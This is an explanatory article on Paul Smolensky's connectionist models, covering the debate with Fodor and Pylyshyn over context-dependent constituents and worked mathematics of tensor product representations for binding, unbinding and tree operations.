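Smolensky and a colleague, Riley, built a model that illustrates the comparison. It answers questions about one electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. One set of units represents whether each quantity goes up, goes down or stays the same. Each unit in another set represents a combination of changes that physics allows, such as a higher resistance with the same voltage and a lower current. The units in this second set jointly encode Ohm's law, which relates these three quantities, though no single unit represents it. The network searches for the state that best fits both the question and the allowed combinations.

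Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always finds the right answer, so the laws of circuits describe its behavior under these ideal conditions. With less time, it is more likely to make mistakes. Given contradictory information, it satisfies as many of the laws as it can, whereas in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The arithmetic of the units explains the network's behavior in all of these cases.

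This is a clear but limited example of rules that hold only approximately, because the designers built in the knowledge by hand and the model handles only one circuit. In the 1988 paper, Smolensky wrote that it was "far from clear" whether networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks, and he thought a substantial empirical assessment was at least a decade away. He did not present the paper as evidence that connectionism was right.

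Several commentators asked what it could mean to call a symbolic theory approximately true. The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine pointed out that such theories explain behaviour as the result of real structured representations and mental operations sensitive to their structure. If a network has no such representations or operations, the symbolic theory may predict the right outputs, but its explanation of them is "fantasy". If the network's weights do make it respect constituent structure, the symbolic theory correctly describes how the network works, and the network implements it.

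Richard Golden, a psychologist, described a case that suits Smolensky better. Probability theory, which deals with degrees of belief, gives the same conclusions as logic when every belief is either certainly true or certainly false, so logic is a special case of it. This gives "approximately true" a precise meaning for inference, and it fits Smolensky's view that networks draw statistical inferences. But it leaves unclear what an approximate constituent would be.

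### Coffee with and without the cup

Smolensky took his example of such a constituent from Pylyshyn. In a debate at the 1984 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, Pylyshyn suggested finding the connectionist representation of coffee by subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee from the representation of a cup with coffee. Smolensky did this subtraction with a deliberately crude set of features. The table shows six of them, with 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one.

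| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown liquid with a flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pattern in the last column represents coffee only as it is in a cup. The liquid has curved sides because the cup does. Smolensky noted that we could equally well start with a can, a tree or a man with coffee, and that each would leave a different pattern. A can of ground coffee might leave dry brown granules and a burnt smell, while a coffee tree might leave berries on a branch. The patterns overlap in various ways, like the faces of relatives, but none of them represents coffee in general.

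A constituent of this kind differs from a classical one in two ways. First, the division into parts is only approximate, because a feature such as brown liquid touching porcelain belongs to coffee and cup together and not clearly to either. Second, the constituent changes with its context. The word "coffee" is the same in "cup with coffee" and "can with coffee", and its context is the words around it. In a network, according to Smolensky, a symbol's context is "manifest inside it", in the activities of the units that make up its pattern.

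The psychologist Denise Dellarosa thought this matched human memory. People who recall a fact often also remember, without trying to, when they learned it or who told them, and psychologists have found it hard to isolate knowledge without such traces.

Smolensky offered the example as a reply to the claim that a distributed pattern has no meaningful parts. He held that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument worked only against networks that give each item its own unit. The pattern for a cup with coffee contains one subpattern for coffee and another for a cup, each made up of the activities of many units. The example shows that a pattern can have parts with their own meanings, at least roughly.

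It does not show that a pattern can record how its parts are related, which is what distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Several commentators raised this difficulty. The philosopher Georges Rey gave the example of thinking that someone loves everyone and thinking that everyone is loved by someone or other, which symbolic theories distinguish by their structure. The computer scientist John McCarthy discussed a network Smolensky had helped build, which stored what people expect to find in different kinds of room. Given that a room had a ceiling and an oven, it inferred that the room also had a coffee cup and no fireplace. But all its features described a single room, so McCarthy could not see how it would learn that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. Smolensky acknowledged that many difficult problems remained in representing complex structures,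 and his tensor products were an attempt to solve them.

### When the parts change their meaning

Fodor and Pylyshyn had a more direct objection to constituents that vary with context. It was their inference about turtles, rabbits and Ferraris, which requires "slower than" to name one relation throughout. Suppose "slower than" behaves like Smolensky's coffee. The two premises and the conclusion then contain three different patterns, which we can call R1, R2 and R3:

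R1(turtles, rabbits), R2(rabbits, Ferraris), therefore R3(turtles, Ferraris)

R1, R2 and R3 are only similar, so no rule of logic guarantees the conclusion. The inference also requires the patterns for "rabbits" in the two premises to refer to the same animals, because rabbits are the only link between turtles and Ferraris.

Smolensky answered that approximate sameness can serve nearly as well as exact sameness. The patterns for coffee in different contexts share features that lead the network to treat them alike. Similarly, a network might reach the conclusion about turtles because the three patterns for "slower than" share whatever features drive the inference. The circuit model shows that a system with no exact internal rules can still give exactly the right answers to a range of questions.

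This is a possible explanation, but Smolensky had not shown that it works for "slower than". He would need to show that the shared features make the inference valid, and that "furrier than" has too few of them to justify the same conclusion.

People also sometimes ignore similarity altogether, which is hard to explain if a representation is nothing but its features. Prince and Pinker gave an example from ice hockey, where a player who hits someone with a raised stick has "high-sticked" them. The verb in "high-stick" sounds exactly like the verb "stick", whose past tense is normally "stuck". But it comes from the noun, so speakers use the regular ending without being taught to. Prince and Pinker concluded that the mind needs some all-or-none mechanism that uses similarity in some cases and disregards it in others.

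Fodor and Brian McLaughlin applied the objection to systematicity in a 1990 paper subtitled *Why Smolensky's Solution Doesn't Work*. The classical explanation assumes that the thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John have the same constituents. If the pattern for John changed from one thought to the other, a system could have the constituents of the first thought without having those of the second. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that constituents that vary with context could not explain systematicity.

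They also stated a strict condition for classical constituents and used it against tensor products as well. An expression is a constituent of a larger one only if it occurs whenever the larger one does. The phrase "cup with coffee" cannot occur without the word "coffee", and the same word occurs in "can with coffee". In Smolensky's example, the part that occurs with the whole is a pattern for coffee in a cup, which other thoughts about coffee need not contain.

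A network could still be systematic if its patterns changed with context in a regular way, so that a network able to form one version of a constituent could also form the others. The coffee example doesn't provide such a regularity. We find the pattern for coffee in a can by subtracting from the pattern for a can with coffee, so the network must already be able to represent the whole. The method therefore does not explain how someone who can think of a cup with coffee, and of a can, can also think of a can with coffee. For that, a network needs a way to build the pattern for a whole from the patterns for its parts and their roles, which Smolensky's tensor products provide.

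## How tensor product representations bind and unbind, 1987 to 1990

Smolensky briefly presented the tensor product method at a conference in 1987, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. His 1990 paper gave the full definitions and proofs, and in it he wrote that the work had begun as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

To build a tensor product representation, we split a structure into pairs of a role and the filler that occupies it. We multiply each filler's pattern by its role's pattern to get a pattern for the pair, then add up the patterns for all the pairs. Hinton and colleagues had already suggested combining each part with its role before adding, and the tensor product is a general way to combine them.

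Some connectionists saw no need for such a method because they expected a network with a good learning rule to find its own way of representing sentences, as a child does. Smolensky answered that the learning rules of the time seemed too weak for this. Even if a network did learn to represent sentences, someone would still have to explain how it did so, and observing much simpler trained networks had explained very little. He also wanted researchers to be able to study how networks learn to parse and interpret sentences without waiting years for a theory of how they learn to represent them.

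### Splitting a structure into roles and fillers

A role decomposition consists of a set of fillers, a set of roles, and a rule that determines which fillers occupy which roles in each structure. Smolensky wrote f/r for the binding of filler f to role r. If we give each position in a string its own role, the string *aba* becomes the set {a/r₁, b/r₂, a/r₃}. If we leave out the verb, "John loves Mary" becomes {John/agent, Mary/patient}.

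A set has no order, so we can list the bindings in any order. The roles now hold the information that word order used to hold, so the last step can safely use addition, which ignores order.

The same structure can be decomposed in different ways. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, a 2016 paper that applied the method to simple inference, distinguishes positional roles, such as "second symbol from the left", from contextual roles, such as "preceded by *x* and followed by *y*". With contextual roles, the middle symbol of *aba* fills the role "preceded by *a* and followed by *a*".

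A decomposition is faithful if no two structures give the same set of bindings. Positional roles are faithful for strings but contextual roles are not, so the past-tense model's trouble with repeated sounds arises in the decomposition. If two structures have the same bindings, no choice of patterns in the later steps can separate them.

### Binding by multiplication

The tensor product of a vector with *n* numbers and a vector with *m* numbers is the array of all *nm* products of a number from one with a number from the other. Suppose three filler units and two role units have these patterns:

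John = (1, 0, 1), Mary = (0, 1, 1)

agent = (1, 0), patient = (0.6, 0.8)

The patterns for John and Mary are the first three numbers of their patterns in the earlier binding problem example. We no longer need the fourth unit, which was active only for "loves".

To bind John to the agent role, we multiply each number in John's pattern by the whole agent pattern, which gives an array with three rows and two columns:

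John ⊗ agent has the rows (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0)

Mary ⊗ patient has the rows (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, 0.8)

The tensor product representation of the sentence is the sum of the two arrays. In general, for a structure with fillers f_i in roles r_i,

s = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

"Mary loves John" has the same fillers and roles, but they are paired differently. Its pattern is Mary ⊗ agent + John ⊗ patient.

| Filler unit | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
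|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.8) |

The two sentences now have different patterns. The last row is the same in both because the third filler unit is active for both names.

Each array has six entries, so the network needs six binding units, one for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit. The two bindings share these units. In "John loves Mary", the unit in the third row and first column has activity 1.6, of which 1 comes from John as agent and 0.6 from Mary as patient. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) gives the general case, in which each entry combines contributions from several fillers, each weighted by one component of its role's pattern.

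If the filler and role units stand for features, a binding unit stands for a pair of features. For example, if the third filler unit means "is human" and the second role unit means "is affected by the action", their binding unit is active when something human is affected by the action. It will be active for anyone who is loved, including people the network has never encountered.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that in a list of features, "John-agent" is no more related to "John-patient" than to "has a handle". We can calculate how closely the corresponding tensor products are related. The dot product of two patterns, which we get by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results, measures how much they overlap. For tensor products it follows a simple rule:

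(f ⊗ r) · (g ⊗ q) = (f · g)(r · q)

The pattern John ⊗ agent has a dot product of 2 with itself and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 with John ⊗ patient. If a network learns something about John as agent by changing an output unit's weights in proportion to John ⊗ agent, the unit's response to John ⊗ patient will change 60% as much. With a separate pool of units for each role, the dot product between the two patterns would be zero and nothing would carry over. In the 1987 paper, Smolensky listed this generalisation across similar roles as one of the method's advantages over pools.

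Moments in time are a natural example of similar roles. Smolensky imagined coding the energy in one frequency band of a speech signal, with the energy level as the filler and the moment as the role. Each moment has a pattern that peaks at one role unit and falls off at its neighbours, so nearby moments have similar patterns. The same scheme works for continuous time if we replace the sum with an integral, ∫ f(t) ⊗ r(t) dt.

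### Exact unbinding

Adding bindings together on the same units is useful only if a network can get them apart again. To find the agent of "John loves Mary", we take the dot product of each row of the array with the unbinding vector u_agent = (1, −0.75):

row 1: 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.75) = 1

row 2: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0

row 3: 1.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 1

The result is (1, 0, 1), which is exactly the vector for John. Applying u_patient = (0, 1.25) gives (0, 1, 1), the vector for Mary. When we apply u_agent to the array for "Mary loves John", we get (0, 1, 1), so we can use the same vector to recover the agent of either sentence.

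The vector's dot product is 1 with the agent role and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the patient role, so unbinding with it recovers whatever is bound to the agent role and cancels whatever is bound to the patient role.

Smolensky proved that unbinding vectors exist if each role in the structure has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. His proof used a standard result about vector spaces, but we can also construct the unbinding vectors directly.

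Let r_i be the role we want to unbind. Of all the weighted sums of the other role vectors, let q be the one closest to r_i, and let p = r_i − q. Then p is at right angles to every other role vector, because otherwise we could move q closer to r_i. It is also not zero, because if it were, r_i would equal q and so would be a weighted sum of the other roles. Since q is itself a sum of the other roles, p is at right angles to q too, and therefore r_i · p = (p + q) · p = p · p. Now set

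u_i = p / (p · p)

This vector has a dot product of 1 with r_i and 0 with every other role. Applying it to the whole structure gives

s u_i = Σ_j f_j (r_j · u_i) = f_i

which is the filler we wanted. ∎

In the example, the multiple of the patient role closest to the agent role is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). Subtracting it from the agent role, (1, 0), leaves p = (0.64, −0.48). Dividing p by p · p = 0.64 gives (1, −0.75), the vector we used above.

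The proof works for any filler, so u_agent will exactly recover any three numbers bound to the agent role, even if no one has ever used that pattern as a name. The roles, however, must be linearly independent, and two role units allow at most two such roles. Including "loves" as a third filler with its own role would therefore require a third role unit.

If two fillers occupy one role, unbinding returns their sum. Suppose we add the patterns for "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally", using only the agent and patient roles. Unbinding the agent role gives John + Bill, and unbinding the patient role gives Mary + Sally, but neither result shows which agent goes with which patient. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem about lists of features, and the tensor product does not solve it unless we also choose finer roles.

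We can also unbind in the other direction to find which role a given filler occupies. The first filler unit is active for John and not for Mary, so the first row of the array contains only John's role. In "John loves Mary" that row is (1, 0), the agent pattern, and in "Mary loves John" it is (0.6, 0.8), the patient pattern. But a filler can occupy several roles. In "John loves John" the first row is (1.6, 0.8), the sum of the two role patterns.

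Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the same formula and the same condition for exact unbinding. They also connect unbinding to linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers often train to read one property, such as the subject of a sentence, from a network's activity. Both apply a linear map to the network's state. If that state is a tensor product representation, the probe is in effect unbinding a role.

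### Approximate unbinding

Computing unbinding vectors takes extra work. A simpler method uses the role vector itself, which Smolensky called self-addressing unbinding. If we apply the agent role (1, 0) to "John loves Mary", we get the first column of the array:

(1, 0.6, 1.6) = John + 0.6 × Mary

The right filler is there, but some of the wrong one is mixed in. Smolensky proved a general formula for this error. Unbinding role *i* with its own vector gives

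s r_i = (r_i · r_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (r_j · r_i) f_j

If we divide by r_i · r_i, we find that each wrong filler f_j has the weight

(r_j · r_i) / (r_i · r_i) = cos θ × (length of r_j / length of r_i)

where θ is the angle between the two role vectors. Both role vectors in the example have length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees, whose cosine is 0.6. If the roles were at right angles, the method would return the right filler, multiplied only by the squared length of the role vector. If the roles pointed in almost the same direction, it would return an almost equal mixture of John and Mary.

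The 0.6 overlap between the roles causes this error, but it also lets a network carry what it learns about John as agent over to John as patient. Exact unbinding removes the error whenever the roles are linearly independent, but it is more sensitive to noise when they are similar. If the patient role were (0.96, 0.28), the unbinding vector for the agent would be about (1, −3.43), and unbinding would amplify any noise in the second column of the array more than threefold.

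### Units that multiply

Most units in the networks of the 1980s added up their weighted inputs, but a binding unit has to multiply the activity of a filler unit by the activity of a role unit. Smolensky used sigma-pi units, which connectionists had already introduced for other purposes. A sigma-pi unit has several input sites, multiplies together the inputs arriving at each site, and then takes a weighted sum over the sites:

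v = Σ_σ w_σ Π_i I_σi

Here I_σi is the *i*-th input at site σ and w_σ is that site's weight. A binding unit needs only one site with a weight of 1 and two incoming connections, one from a filler unit and one from a role unit. When John's pattern is on the filler units and the agent pattern is on the role units, the six binding units take on the values of John ⊗ agent.

Alternatively, the multiplication can take place where connections meet. Smolensky borrowed from Hinton a three-way junction that multiplies the activities on any two of its lines and sends the product along the third. A network with these junctions can both bind and unbind. To unbind, we hold the pattern for the sentence on the binding units and put the unbinding vector on the role units. Each junction multiplies the two activities and sends the result to a filler unit, which sums what it receives. For the third filler unit,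 the sum is 1.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 1, as before.

Smolensky showed that a network can learn its unbinding vectors. We train a set of weights to turn each role pattern into the activity of one dedicated unit, so that (1, 0) activates only an "agent" unit and (0.6, 0.8) only a "patient" unit. This is possible if the roles are linearly independent. In this example, the learned weights for the agent unit are (1, −0.75). If the agent unit then sends its activity back along the same connections, the role units take the pattern (1, −0.75), which is u_agent.

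A network with one set of filler units and one set of role units makes one binding at a time, so the binding units have to accumulate the results. Two copies of these sets, feeding two sites on each binding unit, can bind John and Mary to their roles simultaneously. A network can therefore hold more bindings than it can make at once. Smolensky thought the same was true of people. We perceive a whole scene with a huge number of properties bound to locations, but experiments suggested the visual system binds only a small region at a time, taking about 50 milliseconds for each.

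### Binding as Hebbian learning

Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between two units when both are active. In its simplest form, the weight increases by the product of their activities. Suppose we connect the three filler units directly to the two role units and present John's pattern together with the agent pattern, then Mary's with the patient pattern. The six resulting weights are the six numbers in the table for "John loves Mary".

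Binding and simple associative memory therefore use the same arithmetic. *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (2022) represents the synapses between two populations of neurons as a matrix, which is a sum of products of this kind. The paper calls this a "grotesque oversimplification" of what happens in the brain, but one simple enough to yield workable models of behavioural experiments.

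Self-addressing unbinding corresponds to the usual way of reading a memory that stores pairs of keys and values, and it has the same weakness, interference between keys. *Metalearning with Hebbian Fast Weights* (2018) describes an early version of such a memory by the computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen. Presenting a key returns its value multiplied by the key's squared length, provided the keys don't interfere with each other. Smolensky's roles correspond to the keys, and Mary intrudes into the answer for John because their roles interfere.

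A more careful learning procedure, the Widrow-Hoff rule, adjusts the weights in proportion to the remaining error and repeats until the error is gone. For the two pairs in the example, it would produce a matrix with rows (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (1, 0.5). With this matrix, the agent role vector itself retrieves exactly (1, 0, 1), with none of Mary's vector mixed in. Smolensky considered using such matrices in place of the tensor product, but they are harder to write down and analyse, and the network has to be trained on the pairs repeatedly. With the tensor product, the network can add each new binding to the ones it already holds.

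Smolensky represented the products as unit activities, though the same numbers could equally serve as connection weights. He wanted a pattern for the whole sentence that other parts of a network could process as input, which weights do not directly provide.

### Earlier codes as special cases

Most of the codes that connectionists had used for structured objects are tensor product representations with particular choices of roles and patterns. If we change the patient role in the example from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), each role has a single active unit, and "John loves Mary" has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The left column is John's pattern and the right column is Mary's. These columns are the separate agent and patient pools that Hinton and colleagues described.

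Smolensky called codes with distributed fillers and local roles semi-local. In his circuit model with Riley, the roles were the quantities in the circuit, and each had its own pair of units. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same observation about networks that keep a separate slot for each object, which are tensor product representations whose role vectors each have one active unit.

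If the filler patterns also have one active unit each, every binding has its own unit. NETtalk's input works this way, with letters as fillers and window positions as roles.

Pools and distributed roles contain the same information as long as the role vectors are linearly independent. To turn the pool version of the sentence into the distributed one, we replace each row (x, y) with x times the agent pattern plus y times the patient pattern. For example, the row (1, 1) becomes (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). Unbinding recovers the original rows.

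Smolensky concluded from this equivalence that networks with local, semi-local and fully distributed codes behave the same way, with a few qualifications, if the activity of every unit is exactly a weighted sum of its inputs. They differ when units respond nonlinearly, when the network learns, and when it is damaged. For example, losing a unit from the agent pool affects only the agent, whereas losing a unit that serves both roles affects the agent and the patient. The case for distributed roles therefore has to rest on these differences or on the number of units a network needs, because pools can also represent all the information in a short sentence.

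The past-tense model of Rumelhart and McClelland is a more complicated case, because its roles have parts. The filler is a sound, described by its phonetic features, and the role is the pair of sounds on either side. For "weed", which has the sounds *w*, *i* and *d*, the representation is

w ⊗ r(start, i) + i ⊗ r(w, d) + d ⊗ r(i, end)

where r(w, d) is the role "preceded by *w* and followed by *d*". This role is itself a binding of *w* to the role "followed by *d*", and the model codes it with the features of the two neighbours. The vowel's binding is therefore a product of three patterns, i ⊗ (w ⊗ d), and each unit stands for one feature of the vowel combined with one feature of each neighbour.

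The sound of the regular past tense ending depends on the last sound of the stem. Roles based on neighbours suit the past tense because they make that last sound easy to find, however long the verb is.

Rumelhart and McClelland's model departs from the definition of a tensor product in two ways. With ten features for the central sound and eleven for each neighbour, counting the word boundary, a full tensor product would have 11 × 10 × 11 = 1,210 units, but they kept fewer than half of them. Their units are also either on or off, so a unit that two sounds activate has activity 1 instead of 2. Smolensky treated the code as a tensor product with some units removed, and noted that on-off units need a different kind of addition, in which 1 + 1 = 1. But his proof of exact unbinding assumes ordinary addition and a full set of units, so it does not guarantee that the sounds can be recovered from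 the model's code.

Composite roles also allow us to bring back the verb. McClelland and Kawamoto's model of sentence understanding had output roles such as "loves-agent", whose pattern is the product of a pattern for the verb and a local code for the agent. With such roles, "John loves Mary" becomes

John ⊗ (loves ⊗ agent) + Mary ⊗ (loves ⊗ patient)

The representation of "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" together now differs from that of "John loves Sally" and "Bill hates Mary", although Fodor and Pylyshyn's list of features was the same for both pairs. However, if Bill also loves Sally, John and Bill both fill the role "loves-agent", and unbinding again returns the sum of their vectors.

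Even a code with no apparent multiplication can fit the scheme. Shastri and Ajjanagadde proposed in 1993 that a network binds a person to a role by making their units fire at the same moment. If John gives Mary a book, the units for "John" and "giver" fire together, those for "Mary" and "recipient" fire together slightly later, and those for "book" and "object given" fire together after that. Tesar and Smolensky (1994), in *Synchronous Firing Variable Binding is a Tensor Product Representation*, wrote this activity as an array with a row for each unit and a column for each time slot. The array equals

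(John + giver) ⊗ slot 1 + (Mary + recipient) ⊗ slot 2 + (book + object given) ⊗ slot 3

The time slots are the roles here, and "giver" has become part of a filler. This arrangement can require far fewer activity values. With 1,000 possible fillers and 300 specific roles such as "giver", binding each filler directly to its role with local codes requires 1,000 × 300 = 300,000 activity values. Three time slots require only 3 × (1,000 + 300) = 3,900. Tesar and Smolensky attributed the reduction to binding "John" and "giver" to the same slot, not to the use of time. A network could achieve the same reduction by replacing the three time slots with three groups of units that are all active at once.

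## Trees, symbolic operations and capacity in tensor product representations

Roles such as agent and patient are enough for "John loves Mary", but sentences and thoughts can contain other sentences and thoughts. Linguists usually describe this nesting with trees. In his 1990 paper, Smolensky applied the tensor product method to binary trees, which have a left and a right branch at every branching point and symbols only at the tips. Binary trees are the basic data structure of Lisp, a programming language that early AI researchers used heavily.

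Lisp programs work on trees with three basic operations. Car takes the left branch of a tree, cdr takes its right branch, and cons joins two trees into a larger one. A code for trees is much more useful if a network can perform these operations on patterns of activity.

### One role for each path from the root

We can specify any position in a tree by its path from the root, the top of the tree. The path RL, for example, goes right and then left. Smolensky wrote paths as strings of 0s and 1s, but letters are easier to read. Each path has its own role, and the role r_root is for a "tree" with only one symbol.

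Let the tree for "John loves Mary" be [loves [John Mary]], with the verb on the left and a smaller tree on the right. Its representation is

s = loves ⊗ r_L + John ⊗ r_RL + Mary ⊗ r_RR

The fillers can be the four-unit patterns John = (1, 0, 1, 0), Mary = (0, 1, 1, 0) and loves = (0, 0, 0, 1). If each role has one active unit, every path has its own column of binding units. The columns for LL and LR contain only zeros in this example, so the table omits them.

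| Filler unit | root | L | R | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To take the right branch, we move column R to the root column, RL to L, and RR to R, and set everything else to zero.

| Filler unit | root | L | R | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
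| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is John ⊗ r_L + Mary ⊗ r_R, which represents the tree [John Mary]. Taking the left branch of this tree gives John ⊗ r_root, the symbol "John" alone.

### Tree operations as linear maps

Each number in the new table is either zero or a copy of a number in the old one. Taking the right branch is therefore a linear map, which a layer of units that add up weighted inputs can compute in one step.

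The same is true if the role vectors are distributed, provided that they are linearly independent. The map for the right branch has to turn the role r_Rx into r_x for every path x, and turn all the other roles into zero. We can build it from the unbinding vectors:

T_R(v) = Σ_x (v · u_Rx) r_x

Each term measures how much of r_Rx the vector v contains and returns the same amount of r_x. Applying T_R to the role part of every binding gives the right branch of the whole tree:

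right(s) = Σ_x f_x ⊗ T_R(r_x)

The left branch has a map of the same kind. To join two trees p and q, we put an L at the start of every path in p and an R at the start of every path in q, and add the results:

join(p, q) = Σ_x p_x ⊗ r_Lx + Σ_x q_x ⊗ r_Rx

This is the sum of one linear map applied to p and another applied to q. All of p's paths now begin with L and all of q's with R, so taking the left branch of the result returns exactly p, and taking the right branch returns q. *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (Soulos, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used the same maps in a network that learns which to apply.

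The maps change the roles and leave the fillers unchanged. The map for the right branch will therefore move a new name to the correct position even if the network has never processed the name's pattern. Fodor and Pylyshyn required the operations of a classical system to apply to representations because of their form. These maps meet that requirement at least to the extent that a symbol's position alone determines where it goes.

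Lisp marks the end of a list with a special symbol, nil, and programmers often treat both branches of nil as nil, although other symbols have no branches. The maps must then handle nil differently from other fillers in the same role. Smolensky noted that the maps remain linear if the pattern for nil is not a weighted sum of the patterns for the other symbols, but they no longer operate on roles alone.

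His proofs also assume an unlimited number of role units. A real network can represent trees only up to a maximum depth, and joining two trees makes every leaf one level deeper. If either tree already has leaves at the maximum depth, those leaves are lost.

### John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally

Fodor and Pylyshyn had used the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally against codes made of role features such as "John-agent". Tensor products have the same problem if both clauses share one set of roles. Roles that include the verb, such as "loves-agent", separate these two clauses but fail if both clauses have the same verb. Composite roles that include the clause, such as "agent of the first clause", work in either case. The sentence becomes

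(John ⊗ agent + loves ⊗ verb + Mary ⊗ patient) ⊗ first + (Bill ⊗ agent + hates ⊗ verb + Sally ⊗ patient) ⊗ second

If we unbind "first", we get the complete code for "John loves Mary", with nothing from the other clause. If we exchange Mary and Sally, the code changes by

(Mary − Sally) ⊗ patient ⊗ (first − second)

which is zero only if Mary and Sally have the same pattern or the two clauses do. The composite roles also separate the other combinations of the same names and verbs.

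They solve the problem with "because" too. If we replace "first" and "second" with "effect" and "cause", then "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" and "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary" have different codes.

Composite roles also avoid using a separate feature for every combination of agent, verb and patient. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, that would require 100 million features. Composite roles need 1,100 × 3 × 2 = 6,600 binding units for two clauses, even if every name and verb has its own filler unit.

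Tree roles are composite in the same way. If we join [loves [John Mary]] to [hates [Bill Sally]], John's path becomes LRL, for the left clause, its right branch, and the left position in that branch. Bill's path is RRL. If we added the two clauses without joining them first, John and Bill would both be at RL.

### Building the role vectors from two

The 1990 paper gives each path its own vector, and nothing in the vector for RL has to reflect the vectors for R or L. The paths in a tree are recursive, since each branch is a smaller tree with a left and a right branch of its own. Smolensky left a representation with this property for later work. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing*, presented one at a conference in 1990. They used only two basic role vectors, r_L and r_R, and required that

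join(p, q) = p ⊗ r_L + q ⊗ r_R

for any trees p and q. The tree for "John loves Mary" then becomes

loves ⊗ r_L + (John ⊗ r_L + Mary ⊗ r_R) ⊗ r_R

Multiplying out the brackets gives John the role r_L ⊗ r_R. In general, the role for a path is the tensor product of the basic vectors along it, starting from the leaf. With r_L = (0.6, 0.8) and r_R = (0.8, −0.6), John's role vector is (0.48, −0.36, 0.64, −0.48), so all four units are active.

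A symbol's product has one role vector at depth 1 and two at depth 2, so the arrays have different shapes and we can't add them number by number. Legendre and colleagues kept a separate group of units for each depth. Miyata, Smolensky and Legendre (1993), in *Distributed Representation and Parallel Processing of Recursive Structures*, shared the units across depths by padding the shorter products with a third vector until every product had the same number of factors. Every unit can then help represent symbols at any depth. But each factor now needs at least three units instead of two, so a maximum depth of 5 takes 3⁵ = 243 role units, compared with 63 when the depths have separate groups.

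Smolensky and Legendre's book *The Harmonic Mind* (2006) made recursive representations part of a larger theory of the mind. *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012) summarised the mathematics. It includes a theorem about the infinite matrices that carry out tree operations when there is no limit on depth. Each is the tensor product of an infinite identity matrix and a finite matrix that specifies the operation. A network can therefore handle deeper trees if we add more copies of the same small block of weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that adding memory to a network produces a different network. Here the added weights contain no new information about the operation, though the network does need more units.

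### Many operations in one step

A Lisp program performs one tree operation at a time. If each operation is a matrix, we can multiply the matrices in advance and apply a whole chain of operations at once.

Legendre and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that turns the parse tree of an English sentence into a tree for its meaning. The output has the form [verb [agent patient]] for both active sentences and passive ones, such as "All connectionists are feared by Minsky".

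For a passive sentence, the input has the form [patient [[auxiliary verb] [by agent]]]. A program would find the verb by taking the right branch, then the left, then the right again. It would find the agent by taking the right branch three times and the patient by taking the left branch once. Joining the three parts in their new order would take two more operations and checking for the auxiliary one more, for a total of ten. The network replaces everything except the check with a single matrix of weights. The agent and patient may be whole noun phrases of many words, and the matrix moves them in the same way as single words.

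A single matrix cannot handle both active and passive sentences, because the verb has to be extracted from a different position in each. Legendre and colleagues built a matrix for each kind and added a small circuit that checks for an auxiliary in the position where a passive sentence has one. The circuit's output switches one matrix on and the other off through multiplicative connections. The choice between the matrices is the only nonlinear part of the computation.

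The network represented seven symbols with patterns over three units and could process trees up to depth 4, which takes 93 units for the input and 93 for the output. Seven patterns over three units cannot be linearly independent, but the operations require only that the roles be linearly independent.

Smolensky and Dolan had earlier used tensor products to build a production system, a program made of if-then rules. It matched the rules' conditions against symbolic structures, carried the values of variables into the rules' actions and chose between conflicting rules.

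Smolensky later proved that any function composed of the basic tree operations and substitutions of one symbol for another can be computed by a single linear map on the representations. He concluded that a network can compute such a function without running an algorithm over symbols. The proof does not cover functions that choose between cases, such as the one that handles both active and passive sentences.

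These results concern what a network can do if someone designs its weights. Legendre and colleagues calculated their weights from the definitions of the operations. In slides for a talk, Smolensky (2019) listed recursive structure among the things that networks can certainly have, but he described these as capabilities of knowledge and processing, "not learning".

### How the number of units grows

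A binary tree has one position at the root, two at depth 1, four at depth 2, and so on. Up to depth D, the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^D = 2^(D+1) − 1

Smolensky's guarantee of exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors, so a network needs at least as many role units as there are positions. The tensor product's total number of units is the number of role units times the number of filler units. The table shows the totals for fillers with ten units.

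| Maximum depth | Positions | Binding units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 70 |
| 5 | 63 | 630 |
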